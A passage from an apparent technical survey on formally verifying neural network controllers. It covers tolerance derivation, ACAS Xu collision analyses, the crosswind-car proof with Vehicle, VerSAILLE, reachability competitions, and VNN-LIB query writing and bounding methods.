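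Wang, Margellos and Cannon use a tolerance of the same shape, a constant plus a term that grows with the squared distance, but apply it to the cost of the network's plan. In the tank example, the constant was needed mainly near the target, where their algorithm also had to divide the domain most finely. They subtract the network's error at the target, so its command there is exactly right. Karg and Lucia go further and modify a trained network so that it behaves like the optimal linear controller in a whole region around the target.

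The direction of an error can matter as much as its size, and separate upper and lower tolerances can express this. If the scalar plant only has to stay below x = 1, a command may be too high by up to 2 − x, which is 1 at the limit and 2 at the target. A command that is too low cannot break this limit. Similarly, for the wrench, a torque error that drives the hammer towards the end of its groove is worse than an equal error in the other direction.

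For local robustness, δ should also reflect how steeply the intended controller's output changes with its input. At each reference input, engineers can compute how much the intended command changes within ε and add an allowance for imitation error. The sum must not exceed the command deviation the plant can tolerate there. If it does, a larger δ would only hide the problem, and the engineers need a better sensor or a different controller.

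### Tolerances set by convention

Setting δ to a round percentage of the command range avoids this work, but can make δ too small or too large. If the scalar plant's commands run from −1 to 1, 5% of the range gives δ = 0.1, and the intended controller fails the check when ε = 0.1. Using 15% gives δ = 0.3, and the plant may deviate by more than the permitted 0.2.

A δ that is too small can also make the machine less safe, because engineers may retrain the network until it passes. If δ is set to 0.5% of the range, it equals 0.01. For a network that outputs 0 at x = 0 and meets this limit everywhere, the command at x = 1 is at most 0.1 in magnitude. The next state is then at least 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05, so the robust network cannot bring the plant back.

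The tolerances in the approximate MPC examples differ too much for any one percentage to suit them all:

| Plant | Tolerated error | Share of command range | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor (Hertneck and colleagues) | 0.0051 | 0.26% | above the limit in about 0.1% of runs |
| Drone (Alsmeier and colleagues) | 3 | 5% | 1.35 |
| Reactor (Alsmeier and colleagues) | 0.05 | 10% | 0.00086 |
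| Masses, strictest case (Fabiani and Goulart) | 0.47 | 24% | 0.031 |
| Masses, most tolerant case (Fabiani and Goulart) | 1.78 | 89% | 0.007 |

The first three values in the table are design choices, and the last two are the largest errors the proof method allows, so the table does not rank the plants by how much error they can tolerate. It does show that a 5% tolerance would be about 20 times too loose for the first reactor's proof and needlessly strict for the masses.

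Each command should have its own tolerance, because a single δ for several commands mixes different units, just as a single ε does for several inputs.

If engineers cannot derive δ from the plant, they can try to prove the requirement on the closed loop directly. Karg and Lucia do this for linear plants by checking that the network's commands keep the state inside a chosen region, without comparing the network to an MPC. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) instead certify a limit on how strongly outside disturbances can affect the loop.

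## From safety of the whole system to a property of the network

A network can satisfy all its specified properties and still control the plant badly. For example, a network that always outputs 0 could control the scalar plant used above to derive δ, where next x = 1.1x + 0.5u. The network's outputs stay between −1 and 1, and it is locally robust around every reference input with δ = 0. But x grows by 10% per step, so if it starts at 0.1, it passes 1 after 25 steps.

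Neither property involves the plant. To conclude anything about the plant's safety, someone has to either show that every network with the property keeps the plant safe or analyse the network and the plant together.

### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

The aircraft networks have the same gap between network and system. The 2017 proofs covered only single advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether an aircraft that follows the advisories stays clear of the intruder. They combined the 45 prototype networks with a model of two aircraft and made assumptions that favour the system:

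- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The own aircraft also keeps its speed, and follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- The sensors have no error.

The networks issue an advisory every second. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the networks' range. It counts as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

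Bak and Tran first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Each network then receives only finitely many inputs, so a program can run it on the relevant ones. The program divided the collision states into 1.27 million parts and worked backwards from each, one second at a time. It kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. Whenever this search reached a possible starting state, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with unrounded inputs.

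The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the own aircraft is too slow to get clear. About a minute later, the two aircraft are 309 feet apart.

In another encounter, the advice itself causes the collision. The own aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, is already clear of the path of a much faster intruder coming from behind. The networks then advise right turns for almost a minute, which take the aircraft back into that path. The proof of property 3 does not cover this encounter, because the property's box includes only own speeds of at least 980 feet per second.

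Bak and Tran consider a jump in θ, an input that encodes direction, the likely cause of a collision with a slower intruder. Late in the encounter, the intruder passes directly behind the own aircraft, and θ jumps from −π to π. At that moment the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. A robustness check on these inputs would not compare the situations just before and after the jump, because they lie at opposite ends of the range of θ even though they are physically almost identical.

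Bak and Tran proved that no collision occurs when the own aircraft's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It assumes rounded inputs, so it holds only for an aircraft that rounds its inputs in the same way. It also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. When the own aircraft's speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search again found a real collision.

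Simulation alone could easily have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. Simulation studies of such systems also usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce that number and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

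### From hazard analysis to a formal property

Safety engineering normally starts from the hazard, here a collision, and works towards requirements on the components. In their review of neural network controllers at CERN, Fink and colleagues describe such a workflow for networks:

1. A functional safety engineer analyses the risks with other experts and writes high-level safety requirements.
2. A control engineer turns these into a concrete specification, such as staying within safe temperature limits.
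3. A formal methods expert encodes the specification as a property that a verification tool can read.

If verification fails, the team revises the controller or one of the three descriptions and tries again. If it succeeds, the team deploys the controller and monitors it. A team often must repeat these steps several times before the specification is precise and valid.

Fink and colleagues attribute this workflow to ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI. IEC 61511, the standard for CERN's kind of equipment, is less helpful because it covers safety systems in the process industry but does not consider the use of neural networks in them.

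Several groups handle the requirements in turn because each has its own language. Control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, while formal methods experts use logical formulas. Each tool also tends to accept only the kinds of requirement common in the field it came from, so misunderstandings are common. A formula can be wrong even when everyone agrees on the requirement, as with the missing NOT in the cooling tower's printed assertion, which is an error in the third step. Fink and colleagues hope for tools that safety and control engineers can use directly, similar to FRET at NASA and COMPASS at the European Space Agency.

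The workflow does not cover how to turn a requirement on the plant into a property of the network. "The temperature must never go above 60 degrees" is a temporal property, and Fink and colleagues note that feedback or delayed consequences can make it impossible to restate such a property as a static one.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, carry out the whole reformulation for a small example. (Vehicle is the specification language that Kessler and colleagues used for the gliding drone.) A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The safety requirement is that

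if the wind never changes by more than 1 per step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

Let p_t be the car's sideways position, measured from the centre of the road, v_t its sideways velocity, w_t the wind speed and s_t the sensor reading. The controller f receives the current and the previous reading and outputs a change in velocity, u. In each step,

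w_{t+1} = w_t + d_{t+1}, with |d_{t+1}| ≤ 1,
p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + w_{t+1},
s_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + e_{t+1}, with |e_{t+1}| ≤ 0.25,
v_{t+1} = v_t + u_{t+1}, with u_{t+1} = f(s_{t+1}, s_t).

#### Deriving the network property

The next position is p_{t+2} = p_{t+1} + v_{t+1} + w_{t+2}. Substituting for the velocity and the wind gives

p_{t+2} = p_{t+1} + (v_t + w_{t+1}) + u_{t+1} + d_{t+2}.

The bracket equals p_{t+1} − p_t, the distance the car has just moved sideways. So

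p_{t+2} = 2p_{t+1} − p_t + u_{t+1} + d_{t+2}.

The controller sees readings, not positions. Replacing each position by its reading minus the sensor error gives

p_{t+2} = (u_{t+1} + 2s_{t+1} − s_t) − 2e_{t+1} + e_t + d_{t+2}.

The two sensor errors together contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the change in wind at most 1. The road extends 3 units to each side, which leaves 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 for the bracket. If the last two positions were on the road, both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The network therefore needs the following property:

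for all readings s and s′ from −3.25 to 3.25, |f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25,

where s is the current reading and s′ the previous one. With this property, |p_{t+2}| < 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road at the next step. The same argument then applies to the step after that, and so on without end. It only needs two positions on the road to begin with. A car that starts at the centre, with no wind and no sideways velocity, has them, because it moves by at most 1 in the first step.

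#### What the property requires

The controller u = s′ − 2s makes the bracket zero, so the property requires the network's command to stay within 1.25 of this controller's command at every pair of readings. This bound is an output tolerance δ derived from the plant, as in the scalar example, but it includes no separate allowance for sensor error.

The derivation already accounts for that error because it assumes the worst combination of sensor errors at every step, and the network property covers every reading that such errors can produce. So there is no need to prove local robustness as well. If both readings change by 0.25, the simple controller's command changes by at most 0.75, but a network with the property can change its command by almost 3.25 and still keep the car on the road. Local robustness with a small δ could make the ride smoother, but requiring it for safety would rule out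 some safe networks.

A less accurate sensor reduces the network's permitted error. If the sensor can be off by q, the permitted error is 2 − 3q and the readings range up to 3 + q on each side. With q = 0.5, the network has to stay within 0.5 of the simple controller, and at q = 2/3 the permitted error is zero.

The model is very simple, which affects the constants. It treats the car as a point. If the car were 2 units wide, its centre would have to stay within 2 units of the middle of the road, and the permitted error would drop from 1.25 to 0.25. The model also lets the wind gain 1 unit of speed at every step without limit, and lets the car build up an equal velocity in the opposite direction. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario and point out that a real car would also have to follow a route and avoid obstacles.

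#### Dividing the proof between tools

Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three statements:

- Any controller with the property above keeps the car on the road.
- Any network with a corresponding property of its scaled inputs and outputs has the property above once one converts its numbers back to physical units.
- The trained network has that corresponding property.

They proved the statement about the car by an induction like the one above, using Agda, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person. Such programs are poorly suited to networks, and the largest network anyone had verified entirely in one had a few hundred neurons. The verifier Marabou therefore checks the trained network, and Vehicle makes the translation. The Agda proof then relies on Vehicle's report that the network has the property.

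This division also saves work when the network is retrained. The proof about the car holds for every controller with the property, so only the check of the network has to be repeated.

### Starting from a proved safe rule

The derivation is harder for most plants, but control researchers have already done it for some. The result is often a rule that lists the safe commands in each state, any of which the controller may use. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that turns such a rule into a network property.

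Cruise control is their running example. Suppose a car is g metres behind another that drives at constant speed, and is closing in at v metres per second. If its brakes can reduce the closing speed by B metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop closing in. The state is therefore safe only if

g > v²/(2B).

With v = 20 and B = 5, the gap has to be more than 40 metres. A simplified version of the rule permits an acceleration a for the next T seconds if the gap will still be large enough afterwards:

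g − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

With a gap of 65 metres and T = 1, the rule permits an acceleration of 1, which leaves a gap of 44.5 metres when the car needs 44.1. It forbids an acceleration of 2, which leaves 44 metres when the car needs 48.4. The rule always permits full braking in a safe state, because full braking reduces the gap and the required distance by the same amount. A controller that always follows the rule therefore never leaves the set of safe states, so this set is called an invariant.

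VerSAILLE starts from a rule and an invariant that someone has proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuously changing physical systems. A tool called ModelPlex converts the rule into a formula that is true only for commands that the rule permits. The network property is then that

for every state x in the invariant, the command f(x) satisfies the formula at x.

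If a verifier proves this, the closed loop with the network is safe for an unlimited time, as it is with the original rule. The same argument applies to the car in the crosswind. Its invariant is that the last two positions were on the road, and its rule permits every command within 1.25 of the simple controller's.

The conditions for cruise control contain squared terms, while most verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, which encloses the nonlinear conditions between linear pieces and divides the problem into queries that an existing verifier can handle. The approximation may produce false counterexamples. A ReLU network is linear on a small enough region around any apparent counterexample, so Mosaic can check the exact conditions there with little computation.

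#### Results for vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, which are different from the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 270 ReLUs and handles the case of one particular previous advisory. The safe rule came from earlier research on collision avoidance. The table gives the results for intruders in level flight, excluding "clear of conflict" advisories, with climb and descent rates in feet per minute.

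| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1500 or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1500 or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
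| Strengthen climb to 2500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing as advised when the network switches its advice to descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft are dangerously close. But a counterexample shows only that the network broke the rule, and a rule can be stricter than necessary, so a violation need not lead to a collision. The two "safe" verdicts assume that the intruder flies level. A partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well when the intruder climbs or descends.

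Mosaic lists all the counterexample regions instead of stopping at the first. Engineers can use the list to retrain the network or to switch to a fallback controller in those regions.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It did very well in simulation, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

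#### Rules that leave no room for error

A proved rule can still be useless for a real machine. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot at distance p from a wall. It chooses a speed v towards the wall and keeps it for T seconds. It cannot reverse, so v is at least 0. The rule permits every speed with

p − Tv ≥ 0,

and a robot that follows it exactly never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only permitted speed is 0, and the slightest error in the motor pushes the robot into the wall. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because repeated small errors can still carry the robot forward until it gets there.

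The remedy is to let the robot reverse. If the actual speed can differ from the chosen one by up to δ, the rule becomes

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0.

With T = 1 and δ = 0.01, a robot touching the wall has to choose a reverse speed of at least 0.01. To verify a network f against this rule, one adds the error e as an extra input:

for every p ≥ 0 and every e from −δ to δ, p − T(f(p) + e) ≥ 0.

The paper calls a rule robust if, for any errors within the limits, some choice of commands keeps the system safe. The errors can be in sensing, in carrying out the command, or in the computer's arithmetic. The rule must be robust before anyone can use it to prove a network safe under such errors.

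The 2024 cruise-control rule with freely chosen acceleration was not robust to errors in the command. The simplified rule above shows how this can happen. Close to the edge of the safe set, it permits little except full braking, so if the brakes are slightly weaker than expected, the car leaves the set. The group modified the rule and then verified a network under bounded errors. The rule for vertical collision avoidance was robust to a limited extent. For all their case studies, the group then generated fixed-point versions of the networks, which represent values with a fixed number of binary places. These versions suit small, cheap hardware, and their rounding errors stay within the limits the safety proof allows.

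### Computing where the closed loop can go

Often no proved rule or invariant is available for the plant. One can then use reachability analysis, which computes the closed loop's reachable states step by step and doesn't require a separately stated property of the network.

The main difficulty is that the computed sets tend to be too large. In the scalar plant example, next x = 1.1x + 0.5u and the controller is u = −1.2x. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −1.2 and 1.2. An analysis that keeps only these two ranges includes the case x = 1 and u = 1.2, although the controller gives u = −1.2 when x = 1. The computed range for the next x is therefore −1.7 to 1.7, while the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends to about 202 on each side and the true one to about 0.001. Practical tools therefore track how the command depends on the state, which takes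 more computation.

Lin and colleagues combine network bounds with an analysis of the plant, allowing for errors in the state estimate. For each state, a network verifier computes the range of commands the network could give for any estimate within the error limits. The plant analysis then assumes the worst command in this range and works backwards from the failure states to find all the states from which failure is possible. Each network query is a small input-box problem, but it does not require choosing the output set Y in advance. If the computed range is wider than the true one, the analysis remains valid but may classify some safe states as unsafe.

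#### The 2026 competition

The developers of reachability tools compare them every year on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The table covers ten of them and shows only one network for benchmarks that have several. The starting region is a box, and the table gives the width of each range in the benchmark's own units.

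| Benchmark | Width of the starting ranges | Seconds covered | Tools with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 20 and 1 for the two positions, 0.2 for speeds | 5 | 4 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 0.1 in all four states | 20 | 3 |
| Unicycle | 0.05 for position, 0.01 for angle and speed | 10 | 3 |
| Single pendulum | 0.175 for angle, 0.2 for angular speed | 1 | 3 |
| Rotation of a rigid body | 0.01 in all six states | 3 | 3 |
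| Double pendulum | 0.3 in all four states | 1 | 2 |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 in six of twelve states | 5 | 2 |
| Robot navigation | 0.2 for position | 6 | 2 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.2 for position and angle, 0.1 for their speeds | 10 | 0 |
| Spacecraft docking | 36 for position, 0.56 for speeds | 40 | 0 |

The tools found violations in the remaining two benchmarks. In one, a simple aircraft model leaves its permitted region. In the other, a version of vertical collision avoidance, the outcome depends on the own aircraft's initial climb or descent rate. For each rate, the tools fixed how the pilot responds to an advisory, so their proofs do not cover every response that the original specification allows.

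Many of the starting regions are very small. For the rotating body, each of the six states varies by 0.01. If each state had an operating range of width 1 and no larger region could be proved, covering the full range would take 10¹² regions. CROWN-Reach took 3.2 seconds for one region, so at that rate a single machine would take about 100,000 years to cover the full range.

Proofs on reduced regions show how quickly verification gets harder as the region grows. CORA verified the pole-on-a-cart benchmark after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the region's volume. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with each range reduced to 1% of its width, but for the docking spacecraft, halving the two speed ranges was enough.

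Whether a system meets its specification can also depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. The competition's pendulum controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and in that model the pendulum violates the specification.

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks, but the four tools' verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) likewise call scalability the central obstacle. Their approach joins the copies of the network and the plant for all time steps into one computation. It encloses the plant's curved functions between linear bounds, so that the fast methods for analysing networks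 can process the whole chain on a graphics processor. These methods can then also keep track of how each step depends on earlier ones. If the bounds are too loose, the program splits either a ReLU in the network or the range of a plant state.

A proof of this kind still covers a fixed number of steps from a given starting region. The crosswind proof has no time limit and applies from any two successive positions on the road, but someone had to find the argument that reduces the proof to a single step.

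## Writing the property for a verifier and reading the verdict

Most verifiers take two files, the trained network and a query. The network is usually stored in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the query is written in VNN-LIB, a small language of inequalities used in the field's annual competition. With a VNN-LIB query, a user can only check whether some input satisfies a list of conditions. To check that every output is within its bounds, the user therefore has to search for an input whose output is out of bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues list having to negate the property by hand as one of the format's shortcomings.

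### Two properties in VNN-LIB

Take the two-unit controller f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) and the input-box property

for every x with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.

It is false exactly when some x between −1 and 1 has f(x) < 0 or f(x) > 1. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the assertions are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (or (< Y_0 0.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

X_0 is the network's input and Y_0 is its output. Operators come first, so the first line means X_0 ≥ −1. The verdict "sat" (satisfiable) means some input meets all the assertions, and that input is a counterexample. The verdict "unsat" means no such input exists, so the property holds.

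Local robustness at x0 = 0.45, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, looks much the same. Since f(0.45) = 0.5, the query is:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.40))
(assert (<= X_0 0.50))
(assert (or (< Y_0 0.4) (> Y_0 0.6)))
```

The verdict is "sat", for example with X_0 = 0.5 and Y_0 = 1. The file does not contain x0, ε or δ, so a reader cannot tell from it that this is a robustness property.

When a network scores several actions, the negated property determines whether the query joins the score comparisons with "and" or "or". ACAS Xu advises the action with the lowest score. To prove that it never advises "clear of conflict", the verifier searches for an input where that action's score is below the other four, which takes four comparisons joined by "and". To prove that it always advises "clear of conflict", the verifier searches for an input where at least one other score is lower, which takes four comparisons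 joined by "or".

#### Mistakes in the negation

If the author forgets the negation and asserts that Y_0 lies between 0 and 1, the verifier soon returns an input such as 0, whose output is acceptable. Anyone who looks at this "counterexample" will notice the mistake.

Writing "and" instead of "or" in the last line is more dangerous. No number is both below 0 and above 1, so the verdict is "unsat" for every network, including one that always outputs 5. Swapping the two limits of the input box has the same effect, because no input is both at least 1 and at most −1. A simple precaution is to run the query on a network that clearly breaks the property and check that the verifier finds a counterexample.

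Using >= instead of > can change the verdict. The two-unit controller outputs exactly 1 for every x from 0.5 to 1, which the property allows, but with (>= Y_0 1.0) in the query, all these inputs would count as counterexamples. With some tools, the author has to use >=. The parser of Agate, a verifier in the 2026 competition, did not support strict inequalities.

### Units and scaling

The numbers in a VNN-LIB query have no units, and they have to match the values the network receives. Most networks take scaled inputs, so someone has to convert every limit.

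For the car in the crosswind, the required property was |f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25 for all readings s and s′ from −3.25 to 3.25 metres. In the implementation by Daggitt and colleagues, a separate function first maps readings from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1:

z = (s + 4)/8.

The limits of the box then become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting s = 8z − 4 into the output condition gives

|u + 16z − 8z′ − 4| < 1.25,

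where u is the network's output. An engineer who knows the road can check the figure 3.25 at a glance, but hardly 0.90625 or 16z.

Suppose the author divides by 8 but forgets to add 4 first. The box then runs from −0.40625 to 0.40625, which corresponds to readings from −7.25 to −0.75 metres. A proof over this box would cover no readings from one side of the road, and the verifier would give no warning.

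Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. The safety proof uses metres, the verifier's proof uses scaled numbers, and there has been no practical method for proving that the two fit together. The gap is wider for inputs that are not measurements. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. The query can include the constraint "x = 0 or x = 1", but every such "or" makes verification take much more computation. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the verifier may then return a counterexample with x = 0.97, a value the real input can never take.

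#### Vehicle and CAISAR

In Vehicle, the user writes the property in metres and includes the scaling function in the specification. The compiler then works out the scaled query and translates the same specification into a training objective and a statement for the proof about the car. Without such a tool, the user has to write the property three times and can only compare the versions informally to check that they agree.

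Vehicle also rejects some mistakes before verification starts. Its types record the number of inputs and outputs, so referring to a sixth input of a five-input network causes an error. An undeclared name should also cause an error. The printed crosswind specification contains an undeclared name, "currentSensor", which it uses for the first input after declaring that input as "currentPosition".

The CAISAR platform builds on an established system for verifying ordinary programs. *CAISAR* (2022) explains that the platform's specifications use that system's language, WhyML, and that the platform can rewrite a problem into an equivalent one that the verifier Marabou accepts. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it can also move parts of a specification into the network. This is useful because many verifiers accept only simple conditions on inputs and outputs. For the crosswind property,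 an added layer could compute u + 16z − 8z′ − 4, so that the query only has to limit a single output.

Cordeiro and colleagues report that CAISAR works with far more verifiers than Vehicle and can combine several of them, while Vehicle has the stronger types. They credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap. Neither language can check whether the scaling function in the specification is the one that runs on the machine, so a person still has to do that.

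### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new version's theory and the faults in version 1.0 it is meant to fix. Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so verifiers accepted slightly different dialects. It covered only one network with one input array and one output array. It could not specify whether a property concerned real numbers or the computer's rounded ones, and it had no formal definition of what a query means.

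A query in version 2.0 starts by declaring its networks, each with the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. It can declare several networks, or the same network several times, and can also refer to values in hidden layers. This makes global robustness possible without a specially built network. For the two-unit controller with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
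  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= V[0] -1.0) (<= V[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.05))
(assert (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.05))
(assert (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.1))
```

The line "equal-to f" declares that g is the same network as f. The next assertions require both inputs to be in the domain and at most 0.05 apart, and the last requires Y to exceed W by more than 0.1. The case where W exceeds Y needs no separate assertion, because swapping the two inputs turns it into the first case. The verifier returns "sat", for example with inputs 0.47 and 0.42 and outputs 0.7 and 0.2.

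Version 1.0 required merging the two copies into one ONNX file before verification. The verifier then could not easily detect that the copies were identical, and it analysed a different file from the one in use. "Equal-to" lets a verifier reuse results about one copy for the other. A related declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining.

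#### Number types and meaning

The word "real" in the query allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, though the result may then not hold for the running program. With "float32", the query is about 32-bit floating-point numbers. Roy and colleagues included "real" so that the standard would not exclude the many existing verifiers that ignore rounding. These types describe number formats, not units, so a query that confuses metres with scaled values is still valid.

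The formal semantics defines a query as the question of whether, for the given networks, there are input values that make every assertion true. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. But the answer to a query depends on what the network computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group was formed in 2024 to define one for part of ONNX, but it had not announced a release date when the paper appeared. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore leaves a defined slot for the meaning of the network file, which a future version of ONNX can fill.

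### Why large regions are harder

Bounding each ReLU separately, as in the example with the small network N, is a form of interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the calculation by a range. For the two-unit controller on [−1, 1], it goes as follows:

- x − 0.4 lies in [−1.4, 0.6], so 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) lies in [0, 6].
- x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 5].
- The difference lies in [0 − 5, 6 − 0] = [−5, 6].

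The true range is [0, 1]. To reach the computed minimum of −5, x would have to be at most 0.4 in the first term and equal to 1 in the second. On the small box [−0.1, 0.1], both ReLUs are off, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.

A small box sometimes helps less. The output is always 1 between 0.5 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives [1 − 10w, 1 + 10w] on a box of width w in this range. So it can never prove f(x) ≤ 1 there, however small the boxes are. Proving f(x) ≤ 1.1 would take 50 boxes.

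#### Symbolic bounds

Symbolic methods track how each quantity depends on x. Where both ReLUs are on, they compute 10(x − 0.4) − 10(x − 0.5), the x cancels, and the result is exactly 1.

If a ReLU can be either on or off, the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For an input a between l < 0 and u > 0, Li and colleagues use

α·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. On [−1, 1], this gives 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) ≤ 3(x + 1) and 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ 10α(x − 0.5), so

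f(x) ≤ 3(x + 1) − 10α(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at one end of the interval. It equals 15α at x = −1 and 6 − 5α at x = 1. The tightest upper bound is 4.5, at α = 0.3, where the two values are equal. With α = 0, the bound is 6, the same as interval arithmetic gives. Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that interval bounds are in general the special case in which all the enclosing lines are flat. The same method gives a lower bound of −3.5.

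The symbolic range [−3.5, 4.5] is still much too wide, so the verifier splits the box:

| Box | Interval arithmetic | Symbolic bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−5, 6] | [−3.5, 4.5] | [0, 1] |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | [−5, 6] | [−2, 3] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0.5, 1] | [−4, 6] | 1 | 1 |

After two splits, the boxes [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] cover the domain, and their symbolic bounds together give exactly [0, 1].

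With more than one input, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. Li and colleagues usually prefer the input whose range times the slope of the bounding line is largest, because that input affects the bound most. The more obvious choice is the input with the widest range.

#### What "undecided" means

According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually starts by searching for a counterexample, following the network's gradient towards the forbidden outputs from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes symbolic bounds once for the whole box. It splits the box only if these bounds are too loose to prove the property, and it keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, the verdict is "unknown".

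Suppose the verifier stopped after the first split in the example above. It would have proved the property on [−1, 0], but its bounds on [0, 1] would still allow outputs from −2 to 3. The verdict would be undecided even though the property is true. It would also be undecided if the controller did output 1.5 somewhere and the search had missed it. An undecided verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the property. It can also have a trivial cause, for example a layer type that the tool does not support.

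Engineers can allow more time, try another verifier, or use a fallback controller in the boxes that remain open.

A property that holds without any margin is especially likely to stay undecided. Li and colleagues' procedure succeeds only if the computed bound is strictly on the safe side of the limit. If the property is f(x) ≤ 1 and f(x) reaches 1 in the region, the bound can at best equal the limit. Stating the limit as 1.001 avoids this problem, if the plant can tolerate outputs that high.

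### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report the results of the latest competition, VNN-COMP 2026. Its main track had 24 benchmarks, and these four concern controllers:

| Benchmark | What the queries check | Networks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The ten properties from 2017 | 45 | 186 |
| Cersyve | Whether a safety certificate is valid in the whole state space | 12 | 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 1 | 80 |
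| LinearizeNN | Whether a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear model | 10 | 60 |

In three of them, much of the work went into fitting the problem into a single network. The Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU networks include a model of the plant as well as the controller. In LinearizeNN, the allowed output depends on the input. Version 1.0 could not express this, so the benchmark's developers added connections that copy the inputs to the output.

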